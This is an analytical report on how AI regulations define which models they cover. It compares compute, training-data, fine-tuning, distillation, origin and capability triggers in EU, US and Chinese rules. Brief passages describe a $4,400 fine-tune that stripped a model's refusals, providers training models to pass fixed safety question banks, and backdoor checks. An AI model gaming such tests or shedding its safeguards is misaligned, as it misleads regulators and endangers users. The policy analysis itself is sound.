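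So far, Congress has shown more interest in making biological data easier to use than in restricting access to it. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Congress takes steps to make biological data a strategic national resource* describes bills to sequence wildlife on public land, build automated laboratories and set standards for AI-ready data. Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* describes another bill, which would give researchers a single entry point to federal biological data. These plans need not conflict with the tiers, since a single entry point would be a convenient place to check identities and keep logs.

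### Evasion

The simplest way to evade a data trigger is to not report the biological training data. A developer can copy a public database without anyone noticing, and a cloud provider's billing records do not show what data a model was trained on. Tu's method offers a partial check, much like the one Erben and colleagues suggest for declared compute. The method can show that a model learned from a great many proteins, but not what share of the training data they made up, and outsiders can use it only on models they have access to.

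Developers could also have relabelled their data under the order, because it never defined "biological sequence data". Public databases hold hundreds of millions of protein structures predicted by AI models. A developer could have argued that structures are not sequences, or that sequences generated by another model are not biological. The proposed data levels name structures, which would rule out the first argument.

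Data added after the original training is the hardest case for this kind of trigger. The order's trigger was broad enough that leaving out the viral data would not have exempted Evo 2. A narrower trigger, aimed only at sensitive data, would exempt the filtered model and apply to whoever later added the missing data. That could be a small group spending $80 on computing, which a regulator would be unlikely to notice. Someone who only puts the data in a prompt would not set off the trigger, because they have not trained a model.

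### Ageing

The 10²³ threshold may last longer in biology than a fixed threshold does for chatbots. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov examined more than 360 models and found that the rapid growth in compute ended around 2021. Epoch AI's early analysis had found that compute for biology models grew eight- to tenfold a year, which suggested the threshold would soon be out of date. At eightfold growth, successors to models using a tenth of the threshold compute would reach it in 13 months. The threshold is still a rough measure, because the largest protein language models take about ten times as much compute as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and so cross the threshold first regardless of what they can do.

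Unlike a compute figure, a definition based on the type of data does not need regular updates, but how much the data matters can change. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model can gain a dangerous ability only from data closely related to it, and they say their tiers would need revision if models learned to generalise from simpler data. Some models already manage with less than the framework assumes. Data that is already public will stay public, and new data may come from countries without such rules. The category of biological models is also becoming less distinct. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts Evo 2 and frontier chatbots under the same heading.

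## Fine-tuned and distilled models

Restoring the filtered protein models' lost ability cost only about $80 because the original training had already produced the models' other abilities. Anyone who fine-tunes a model starts from its finished weights, and so keeps most of what the original training produced. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that fine-tuning usually takes under 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, and sometimes under 0.01 per cent. If a company used 10²³ FLOP to fine-tune a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a rule that counted only the new compute would understate the total by a factor of about 300.

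Most fine-tuning changes how a model uses its abilities and adds little to them, but small changes can matter a great deal. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog's summary of a congressional report, describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Spending an estimated $4,400 cut its refusal rate from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. At the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used, that buys about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, far too little to teach a model hacking from scratch.

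Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, which transfers ability without copying any weights. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute. Orca, a student of ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and another student used a fiftieth of its teacher's. That last student may also be weaker than its teacher, so these figures are not all savings for the same ability. Kickstarting, a related method, allows a student to overtake its teacher.

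The arithmetic for an invented case looks like this. A teacher with 200 billion parameters, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, writes one trillion tokens of text. A student with 30 billion parameters then trains on them:

- writing the text: 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 4 × 10²³ FLOP
- training the student: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Generating the text with the teacher model and training the student on it takes 5.8 × 10²³ floating-point operations in total, about a fiftieth of what it took to train the teacher. The EU would count both steps if the text stayed private, but it exempts the teacher's training, so the student is far below the 10²⁵ threshold. A company that buys the text through another developer's paid service may not be able to calculate the compute used to generate it, because the company may not know how large the teacher is.

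### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats a modifier as a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as an indicator of such a change, so a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

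For an original model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold is therefore 10²⁵ FLOP. A fine-tune of 10²³ FLOP uses a hundredth of that, so it doesn't make the modifier a provider. At 2024 prices, the modifier could spend almost $7 million on chips before it had any obligations to the Commission. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

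The threshold is relative because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would catch modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. The relative threshold applies only to modifications by others because, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out, further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it takes. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, it can be hard to tell which of them modified it, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

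Many developers keep their training compute secret, so the guidelines include a substitute threshold for modifiers who don't know the figure and can't estimate it. If the original model is in the strictest tier, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Original model | Line if the modifier knows the compute | Line if it cannot find out |
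|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, strictest tier | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, outside that tier | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |

The threshold in the second row is lower by a factor of about 90. This gives modifiers a good reason to make an estimate, and they often can for open-weight models because anyone can count the parameters. But it also means that a developer's customers can take on legal duties because the developer kept information secret.

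A modifier that crosses the compute threshold usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model was in the strictest tier, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all of the tier's duties, including risk assessment and security. For the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, raising the compute used for changes from 9.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes a company from having none of a provider's duties to having all of them.

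The one-third threshold is high. DeepSeek used about a fifth of V3's pretraining compute to turn it into R1-Zero, which was far better at competition mathematics. Another company doing the same work would have fallen below the threshold. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines don't bind the courts. It concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

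The rule also fits awkwardly with the 10²⁵ threshold. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and company B adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, is over the threshold, but on the numbers alone neither company has to notify anyone, because A's own training stayed below the threshold and B added less than a third of the original compute. If B had added 4 × 10²⁴, it would have become the provider of a model with a total of 1.3 × 10²⁵, because the Commission counts the compute behind reused weights. Similarly, three companies could each add 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the 3 × 10²⁵ model, nearly doubling its compute, and all stay below the one-third line. The guidelines don't explain how to add up successive changes by different companies.

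### The case for 15 per cent

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower compute threshold for fine-tuning in February 2025, five months before the guidelines appeared. They were writing mainly about Biden's executive order, which left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer could have trained a model to just below that threshold, then called the rest of the training fine-tuning.

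Counting every fine-tune would have swamped the regulator. Hugging Face already hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that measurably improves a model's general ability. Loss varies by about 1 per cent by chance, so they required a fall of 2 per cent to be 95 per cent sure of a real improvement. According to the scaling law they used, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15, which gives:

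extra compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4 per cent

They rounded this up to 15 per cent, so fine-tuning would count towards the threshold only if it used more than that share of the original compute. By the same formula, the Commission's one-third corresponds to a fall in loss of about 4 per cent.

The 15 per cent threshold would have covered the training behind R1-Zero, but not OpenAI's o1, whose extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's compute. The formula describes the effect of doing more of the same general training, but reinforcement learning can add much more ability per operation. Pistillo and Villalobos also mention a fine-tuning method that drastically improved results with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute. Their threshold is a reasonable way to find disguised pretraining, but it works poorly for finding a model that someone has made much better at one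 dangerous task.

For distilled models, they suggest that regulators allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold. A student trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP might then count as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵. Their examples range from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 50, so multiplying every student's compute by ten would be badly wrong for many. They acknowledge that the estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

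They raise a similar concern about model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of training a new one from scratch. If this saves 76 per cent of the compute, the top of their range, a model that would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ and falls below the EU threshold. The Commission has since narrowed this loophole by counting the compute used to train reused weights.

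### Fine-tuning and distillation in American law

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. It covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. For an original model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations, that was about 30 per cent of the original training compute, close to the EU's threshold of one third. Because the number of operations was fixed, the share would have been 6 per cent for an original trained with 5 × 10²⁶.

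The clause applied only if the starting model was already covered. As Pistillo and Villalobos read it, a company could have taken a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10²⁵, and stayed outside the bill with a total of 1.4 × 10²⁶. A May 2024 draft might have prevented this, because it covered models trained with enough compute to be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Legislators replaced that test before they passed the bill.

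SB 53 and New York's final RAISE Act closed the gap by counting later fine-tuning. According to the law firm Davis Polk, this includes training applied to "a preceding foundation model". But neither law sets a minimum like the EU's one-third threshold, which creates a new problem. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and fine-tunes it with 10²¹. If the original run counts, the start-up has a frontier model after spending less than $1,000 on computing. If only the start-up's own training counts, a company could buy a nearly finished model and complete it without crossing the compute threshold. The revenue floor makes the first reading less harsh, since a small company would owe only the basic disclosures.

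New York came close to regulating distillation directly. According to an article in the National Law Review, the bill that the legislature passed in 2025 covered models above a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as well as any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. At 2024 prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, so the clause would have covered distilled models trained with less than a tenth of the general threshold.

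The bill would still not have covered the hypothetical student model above, which would have cost about $400,000. It also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. In practice, it would mostly have covered the smaller, cheaper versions that leading companies make of their own models, and seldom a copy made by an outsider.

The final act does not include the clause. MultiState reports that the act's definition leaves distilled models out. A later National Law Review article describes them as covered, but it appeared before the legislature passed the final amendment. A distilled model now falls under the act only if its own training takes more than 10²⁶ operations.

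### Bans based on a model's origin

A rule can also apply because of a model's descent, without any compute threshold. China, for instance, expects public chatbots to use base models that developers have filed with the authorities. In the United States, a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) recommends restricting models because Chinese companies developed them. Its main proposals include barring such models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover federal systems, and contractors could apply for a narrow waiver. The committees' two Republican chairmen made these recommendations, which are not yet law.

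The restrictions would affect widely used products. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

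The chairmen worry mainly about dependence on the models. They compare them with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread because it was cheap and worked well, and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports this comparison. The company told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months, but that it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately.

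The chairmen also fear that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. The risk of hidden flaws is the best argument for regulating by origin, because a buyer who cannot rule them out by testing has to decide whether to trust the developer. Testing does reveal some flaws, however, and independent researchers used it to find that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

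Other reasons in the report support the ban less well. The chairmen point to the hacking ability of Zhipu's model, and to attackers who used a DeepSeek model when they broke into South Korean banks. Barring federal contractors from using these models would not stop attackers from downloading the same weights. The chairmen also object that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. A ban might punish those developers commercially, but it would not make their models less capable.

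Chinese experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the point about costs is supported by the committees' own conclusion that American developers offered no open model with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. According to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees also accept that running the models on servers in the United States, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

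A ban based on origin would also treat very different models alike. Airbnb's tool for summarising support calls would face the same rule as a model that can write cyberattacks, if both were used in federal contract work. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the administration has considered a milder plan to make companies disclose which Chinese models they use, partly to avoid restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing.

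Any ban would need to define descent, and the EU's rule would be a bad one to borrow. If heavy retraining made a contractor the provider of a new American model, the contractor could escape the ban even if hidden flaws survived the retraining. If any reuse of Chinese weights counted as descent, Composer 2 would remain Chinese no matter how much work Anysphere put into it. A definition that included distillation would be even harder to apply. The chairmen themselves say that leading Chinese models learned partly from American ones, so those models would count as descended from both Chinese and American models.

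### Establishing descent

The easiest evidence to obtain is a declaration by the company. Under the disclosure plan, companies such as Airbnb would have to name the Chinese models they use on their websites, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). But a company can conceal a model's origin, or not know it because a supplier modified the model. The public learned about Composer 2's Chinese base model only after an outside developer identified it.

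Documentation gives a regulator more to check. The chairmen recommend a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials", similar to an ingredients list. If each supplier had to pass on such a list, a buyer could trace a model back through several rounds of modification. The list would still be reliable only if every company in the chain told the truth.

Investigators can test those claims by comparing the two models statistically. If they have both models' weights, they can compare them directly. Light fine-tuning changes most weights only a little, whereas separately trained models start from different random values and end up with very different weights. If investigators can only query the suspect model, they can give both models the same prompts and count how often the answers agree. Unrelated models also agree quite often, because many prompts have one obvious answer, so investigators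 need to test a group of unrelated models to learn how much agreement is normal.

The chance of a false match rises with the number of possible parent models. Suppose, for illustration, that a test wrongly matches 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. If an agency used it to compare a product with 25 Chinese base models, and the errors were independent, a product with no Chinese ancestor would have a 22 per cent chance of at least one false match. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the agency would have to cut the error rate for each pair to about 0.04 per cent, and a test that strict would miss more of the real descendants. The agency would do better to treat a match as a reason to demand training records than as proof of descent.

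Distillation is harder to detect than fine-tuning because the student model has its own weights. Two models may also give similar answers because they learned from the same public text or the same teacher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check whether developers have used distillation or fine-tuning to get around compute thresholds.

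The teacher's developer may have better evidence, since it can see who is collecting answers in bulk. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic described industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude in October and stopped users from editing conversation histories, which had helped them extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its June policy framework that large developers monitor for such attempts and have channels for reporting them to a government agency and to one another. These records could show that someone collected millions of answers, but investigators would still need the student's training records or a witness from the company that trained it to prove which model was trained on them.

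## China's filing rules, data tests and export list

In July 2023, seven government bodies issued China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The rules cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. Whether they apply to a chatbot doesn't depend on how much compute was used to train it or which models it was derived from. A company that trains a model and uses it only internally is exempt, however large the model is.

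Article 17 imposes the heaviest duty only on providers of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities." They must apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, for a security assessment, and must also file their algorithms. An earlier draft would have required an assessment for every generative AI service open to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

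The phrase comes from a 2018 rule on online platforms. The rule covers forums, chat groups, short video, live streaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or could mobilise people for a particular activity. It sets no minimum number of users, so a Chinese chatbot with a hundred users may have to file if it is the kind of service that could sway opinion. Röttger and colleagues, by contrast, want European regulators to count a model's users.

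This trigger depends on how a company uses a model, so it is closer to behaviour-based than process-based, although it can be applied without testing the model. It is hard to evade, because a company cannot secretly offer a chatbot to the general public, and it has no numerical threshold that could go out of date. But it takes effect only when a company prepares to launch a service, which is too late to require protection against theft of the model during training.

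### How a provider files

The algorithm filing is the simpler of the two procedures. Within ten working days of launch, the provider tells the CAC what the service does and what type of algorithm it uses, and attaches a self-assessment.

The filing for the model itself comes before launch and takes much more work. The provider tests its training data and model, or hires an outside assessor to do so, and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office with supporting material such as the test questions. The provincial office reviews the file and passes it to the national regulator, which publishes a list of the services it has accepted. Despite its name, the procedure works more like a licence than a notice.

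Providers first worked from TC260-003, a technical document named after the standards committee that issued it in February 2024. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the final version added a security assessment of the hardware and software behind a model. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced TC260-003 on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates the new standard, whose drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and other companies that have to meet it.

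The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended, so it is not binding by itself. But its introduction lists filing as one of its purposes, and a provider that ignored the standard would have trouble passing the review. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

TC260-003 also required providers that built on another company's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. The national standard omits this rule and makes it optional for a service to disclose which foundation model it uses. Under the filing system, however, a service that only calls a filed model through an interface can go through a lighter local registration. Start-ups therefore still have a good reason to choose a filed model, because they avoid most of the testing.

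### Tests of the training data

The standard sorts unacceptable content into 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as stealing trade secrets, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, matter mainly for services such as medical information.

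The data tests cover the first 29 risks. Before collecting data from a website or other source, the provider takes a random sample, and it must reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collection. Before training, it must then filter all the data with keywords, software classifiers or human reviewers.

An assessor samples the filtered data as well as the model's answers:

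| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
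| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

Only the 5 per cent limit for data sources and the 90 per cent mark for answers are in the standard's main text. The other figures are in an appendix of assessment methods that the standard labels "for reference".

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the software would have to check about 1.5 trillion, and the full collection could pass with as many as 300 billion unacceptable tokens. The provider must also keep records of where its data came from, get consent for personal information, and mix foreign and domestic sources in "reasonable" proportions, which the standard does not quantify.

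The biological trigger in Biden's executive order used data to find models that might be dangerous, whereas the data checks in China's standard are meant to keep objectionable material out of services that the rules already cover. A large set of virus genomes would pass these checks easily if its source and licence were in order, because none of the 29 risks clearly applies to it.

### Tests of the answers

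To test the answers, the provider builds three banks of questions and updates each at least once a month. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk involving core values or discrimination and at least 20 for each of the others. The assessor draws 1,000 of them and counts the answers that contain none of the risks. The standard defines the answers as the model's raw output, so a filter that cleans up the text afterwards should not improve the score.

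A model could do well on this test by refusing nearly everything, and the other two question banks are there to prevent that. One has at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the other has at least 500 it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot would therefore fail if it changed the subject whenever a user mentioned Chinese politics instead of giving an acceptable answer.

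The provider also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination.

The sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to distinguish most models slightly below the 90 per cent mark from those slightly above it. If the answers are independent, a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 88 per cent has about a 3 per cent chance of passing one such test, and a model at 92 per cent has about a 99 per cent chance. But a single average across all the risks can hide a serious failure on one of them. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, including 50 about incitement to terrorism, and a model answers all 50 unacceptably. A random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of them, and the model would still pass if it answered 93 per cent of the rest acceptably.

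A provider can also easily train its model to pass the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it does not require the final assessment to use different questions. A model trained on its provider's own bank may pass without being much safer on other questions, though the CAC can reduce this problem by asking its own questions.

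### What the tests leave out

The standard has no tests of a model's capabilities, such as whether it can break into a network, help someone make a pathogen, copy itself to another computer or deceive its developers. The closest of the 31 risks are promoting terrorism, endangering national security and endangering another person's health, and all three concern the content of a model's answers. The provider must also check its model for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret signal sets off), but this check doesn't measure what the model can do.

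Two chatbots that give equally acceptable answers to all the test questions would get the same result, even if only one can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. A question bank could include requests for help with hacking, but a model with this ability would score well by refusing them, and anyone who found a way around the refusal could still use the ability.

The filing rules also leave out models that never become a public service in China. A developer could train a model with 10²⁷ operations and let its own staff use it for research without filing anything, while California's law would already treat the company as a frontier developer. China's filing system was never mainly about catastrophic accidents, and it does cover small models that show political bias or defame people, which no compute threshold in the United States or Europe would catch.

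### Guidance on dangerous capabilities

Two Chinese documents from 2025 deal with such dangers more directly, but neither is binding. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which cybersecurity bodies published in September under the CAC's guidance, covers loss of human control over AI and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It grades risk by where people use a system, how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it. A model that helps run a power grid would therefore rank as riskier than the same model on a recipe website. The framework does not turn these factors into a compute figure or a test score, so two regulators could easily grade the same system differently.

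The other document is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. It works much like the capability thresholds that Western developers set for themselves. For dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release, and a developer should suspend work on one that crosses the red line.

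When the laboratory tested leading models in July 2025, none had crossed a red line. Most had passed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none had reached it for cyberattacks. The cyberattack results are now far out of date because models have become much better at hacking. Developers face no legal consequences for ignoring the lines.

China still has no general AI law that could make such lines compulsory. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to monitor AI risks and strengthen supervision, but does not specify which models should get more attention. The courts have started to clarify who is liable for harm. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was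 at fault. Under the official commentary, developers and providers are expected to take more care as a system becomes more autonomous, and the court sets a harsher standard for AI in physical machines such as robots. A system's autonomy therefore affects how a court judges a company after an accident, but does not create a duty to test the model beforehand.

### The draft export list

A draft on exports is the first Chinese rule to include both compute and measured capability. On 16 October 2026, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The notice by 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry, places 23 of them in AI, covering large models, computing clusters, information processing and agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision). The rest concern solar power and biomedicine.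 Exporters could not send prohibited technologies abroad and would need a licence for restricted ones.

The ministry says the AI controls are meant to keep the technology safe and under human control, and do not target any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes them as a move to limit transfers of tools that China considers vital to its security and its competition with Washington. The draft fits both accounts because it includes tools for writing malicious code as well as advanced models with no particular link to crime.

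The draft does not use one kind of trigger throughout. Some entries name a function, others set a level of performance, and others depend on how a developer trained the model. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine 南风窗, gives the details of several:

| Technology | Main basis of the definition | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Function | Prohibited |
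| Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Training data | Prohibited |
| High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Function and performance | Prohibited |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Function | Restricted |
| Models trained on China's "important data" and then offered as a service | Training data | Restricted |
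| Core technology of the largest or best models | Compute, size or performance | Restricted |
| Advanced planning, teamwork and tool use by agents | Performance | Restricted |

"Core data" and "important data" are categories in China's Data Security Law. Core data bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy and other major public interests, and important data is the next level down.

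The entry for large models restricts a model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions: it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, it has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The American state laws do not combine triggers in this way. A leading model trained on very little compute would stay below the first threshold, as some of Anthropic's models did, but would still meet the third condition.

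The parameter threshold is the crudest of the three, because it also counts the idle parameters in mixture-of-experts models. A model with 2.1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is less than half the EU's threshold, but China would restrict the model. A developer could also cut the model to 1.9 trillion parameters with little loss of ability.

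The threshold for the top-ten condition rises as models improve, but which models meet it depends on the ranking the ministry uses. A model ranked seventh on a programming benchmark may rank twentieth on a general one.

The restrictions on agents read more like an engineering specification. An agent technology is restricted if it meets any one of these descriptions:

- it breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and succeeds at 90 per cent or more of the steps
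- it coordinates at least 60 agents at once, which agree at least 85 per cent of the time and take no more than twice as long as a single agent
- it can use at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90 per cent of the time, and succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time when it combines three or more

These figures depend heavily on the tasks in the test. An exporter that wanted to avoid a licence could pick harder tasks and report 88 per cent. The planning threshold is also lower than it seems. If each step is independent and an agent succeeds at it 90 per cent of the time, the agent will complete all 20 without a mistake only about 12 per cent of the time. Many ordinary commercial agents might soon exceed that.

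In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson says that most of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators, and that the ministries will remove technologies that are no longer advanced. Removing them makes sense if the rule is meant to protect a technological lead, because there is little point in restricting what foreign companies already have. It would be a poor way to update a safety rule, because a tool for writing malicious code can still do harm after competitors produce a better one.

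### What counts as an export

Foreigners could still use Chinese AI under the list. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that, according to the ministry, the rules mainly depend on whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as such a transfer, but access through a website, an app or a programming interface does not, nor does a light version that runs on a user's own device.

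Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 shows how this would work. According to 荣, it has more than two trillion parameters, and Baidu has not published its weights. Under the draft, Baidu could use the model to answer a German company's questions over the internet without a licence, but it would need one to install the model in that company's data centre. To put the model on its own cloud abroad, Baidu could get an automatic licence, which the ministry says will be issued almost immediately.

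The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. 荣 gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is below the parameter threshold at 1.6 trillion but ranks in the world's top ten. The draft would not restrict it, because DeepSeek has published its weights. Nor would it restrict the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, although both exceed two trillion parameters. Publishing a restricted technology for the first time would require only an automatic licence.

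These exemptions make sense if the aim is to help Chinese companies sell abroad and keep some control over their most valuable unpublished work, but they are harder to justify as a precaution against misuse. Under the rules for large models, a company needs more permission to install a closed model for one known foreign customer than to publish the weights for everyone, including criminals. The proposed ban on malicious-code technology would address part of this problem, but a powerful general model can also write malicious code.

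Foreign companies could also distil a restricted model through its online service without needing a licence, so Chinese developers themselves would have to watch for bulk collection of answers.

Registration began on the day of the announcement and will continue until the final list takes effect. Before an export, a company must tell the commerce ministry who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. The requirement covers sales and licences of intellectual property, and any change that puts the technology's owner under foreign control. 荣 connects the rule on foreign control with Manus, an agent company that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered the parties to cancel the deal.

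*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the first registrations for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. The news came from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which had a reason to reassure the industry. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that AI companies can continue their commercial work "as usual". The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, so the thresholds may still change.

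## The US government's capability test for cyber risk

On 12 June 2026, four months before China published its draft list, the US Commerce Department used export law to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence, and the company withdrew both worldwide. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that called for a government test of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and for a voluntary scheme in which developers could submit their models. The order's trigger depends only on a model's behaviour, regardless of its compute, its training data or the size of its developer, whereas the 2023 order that Trump revoked used the number of training operations.

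### From Claude Mythos Preview to an executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the mistakes in software that let an attacker in. *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, cites growing concern that models such as Mythos can find hidden vulnerabilities in real software and exploit them without human help. It matters a great deal who gets access to such a model first, because defenders can also use it to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

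Until then, the administration had mostly opposed regulating AI. In May, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, discussed a New York Times report that the White House was considering a review of models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, would be among the first agencies to get access. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. Trump was due to sign an order in May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony because of concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China.

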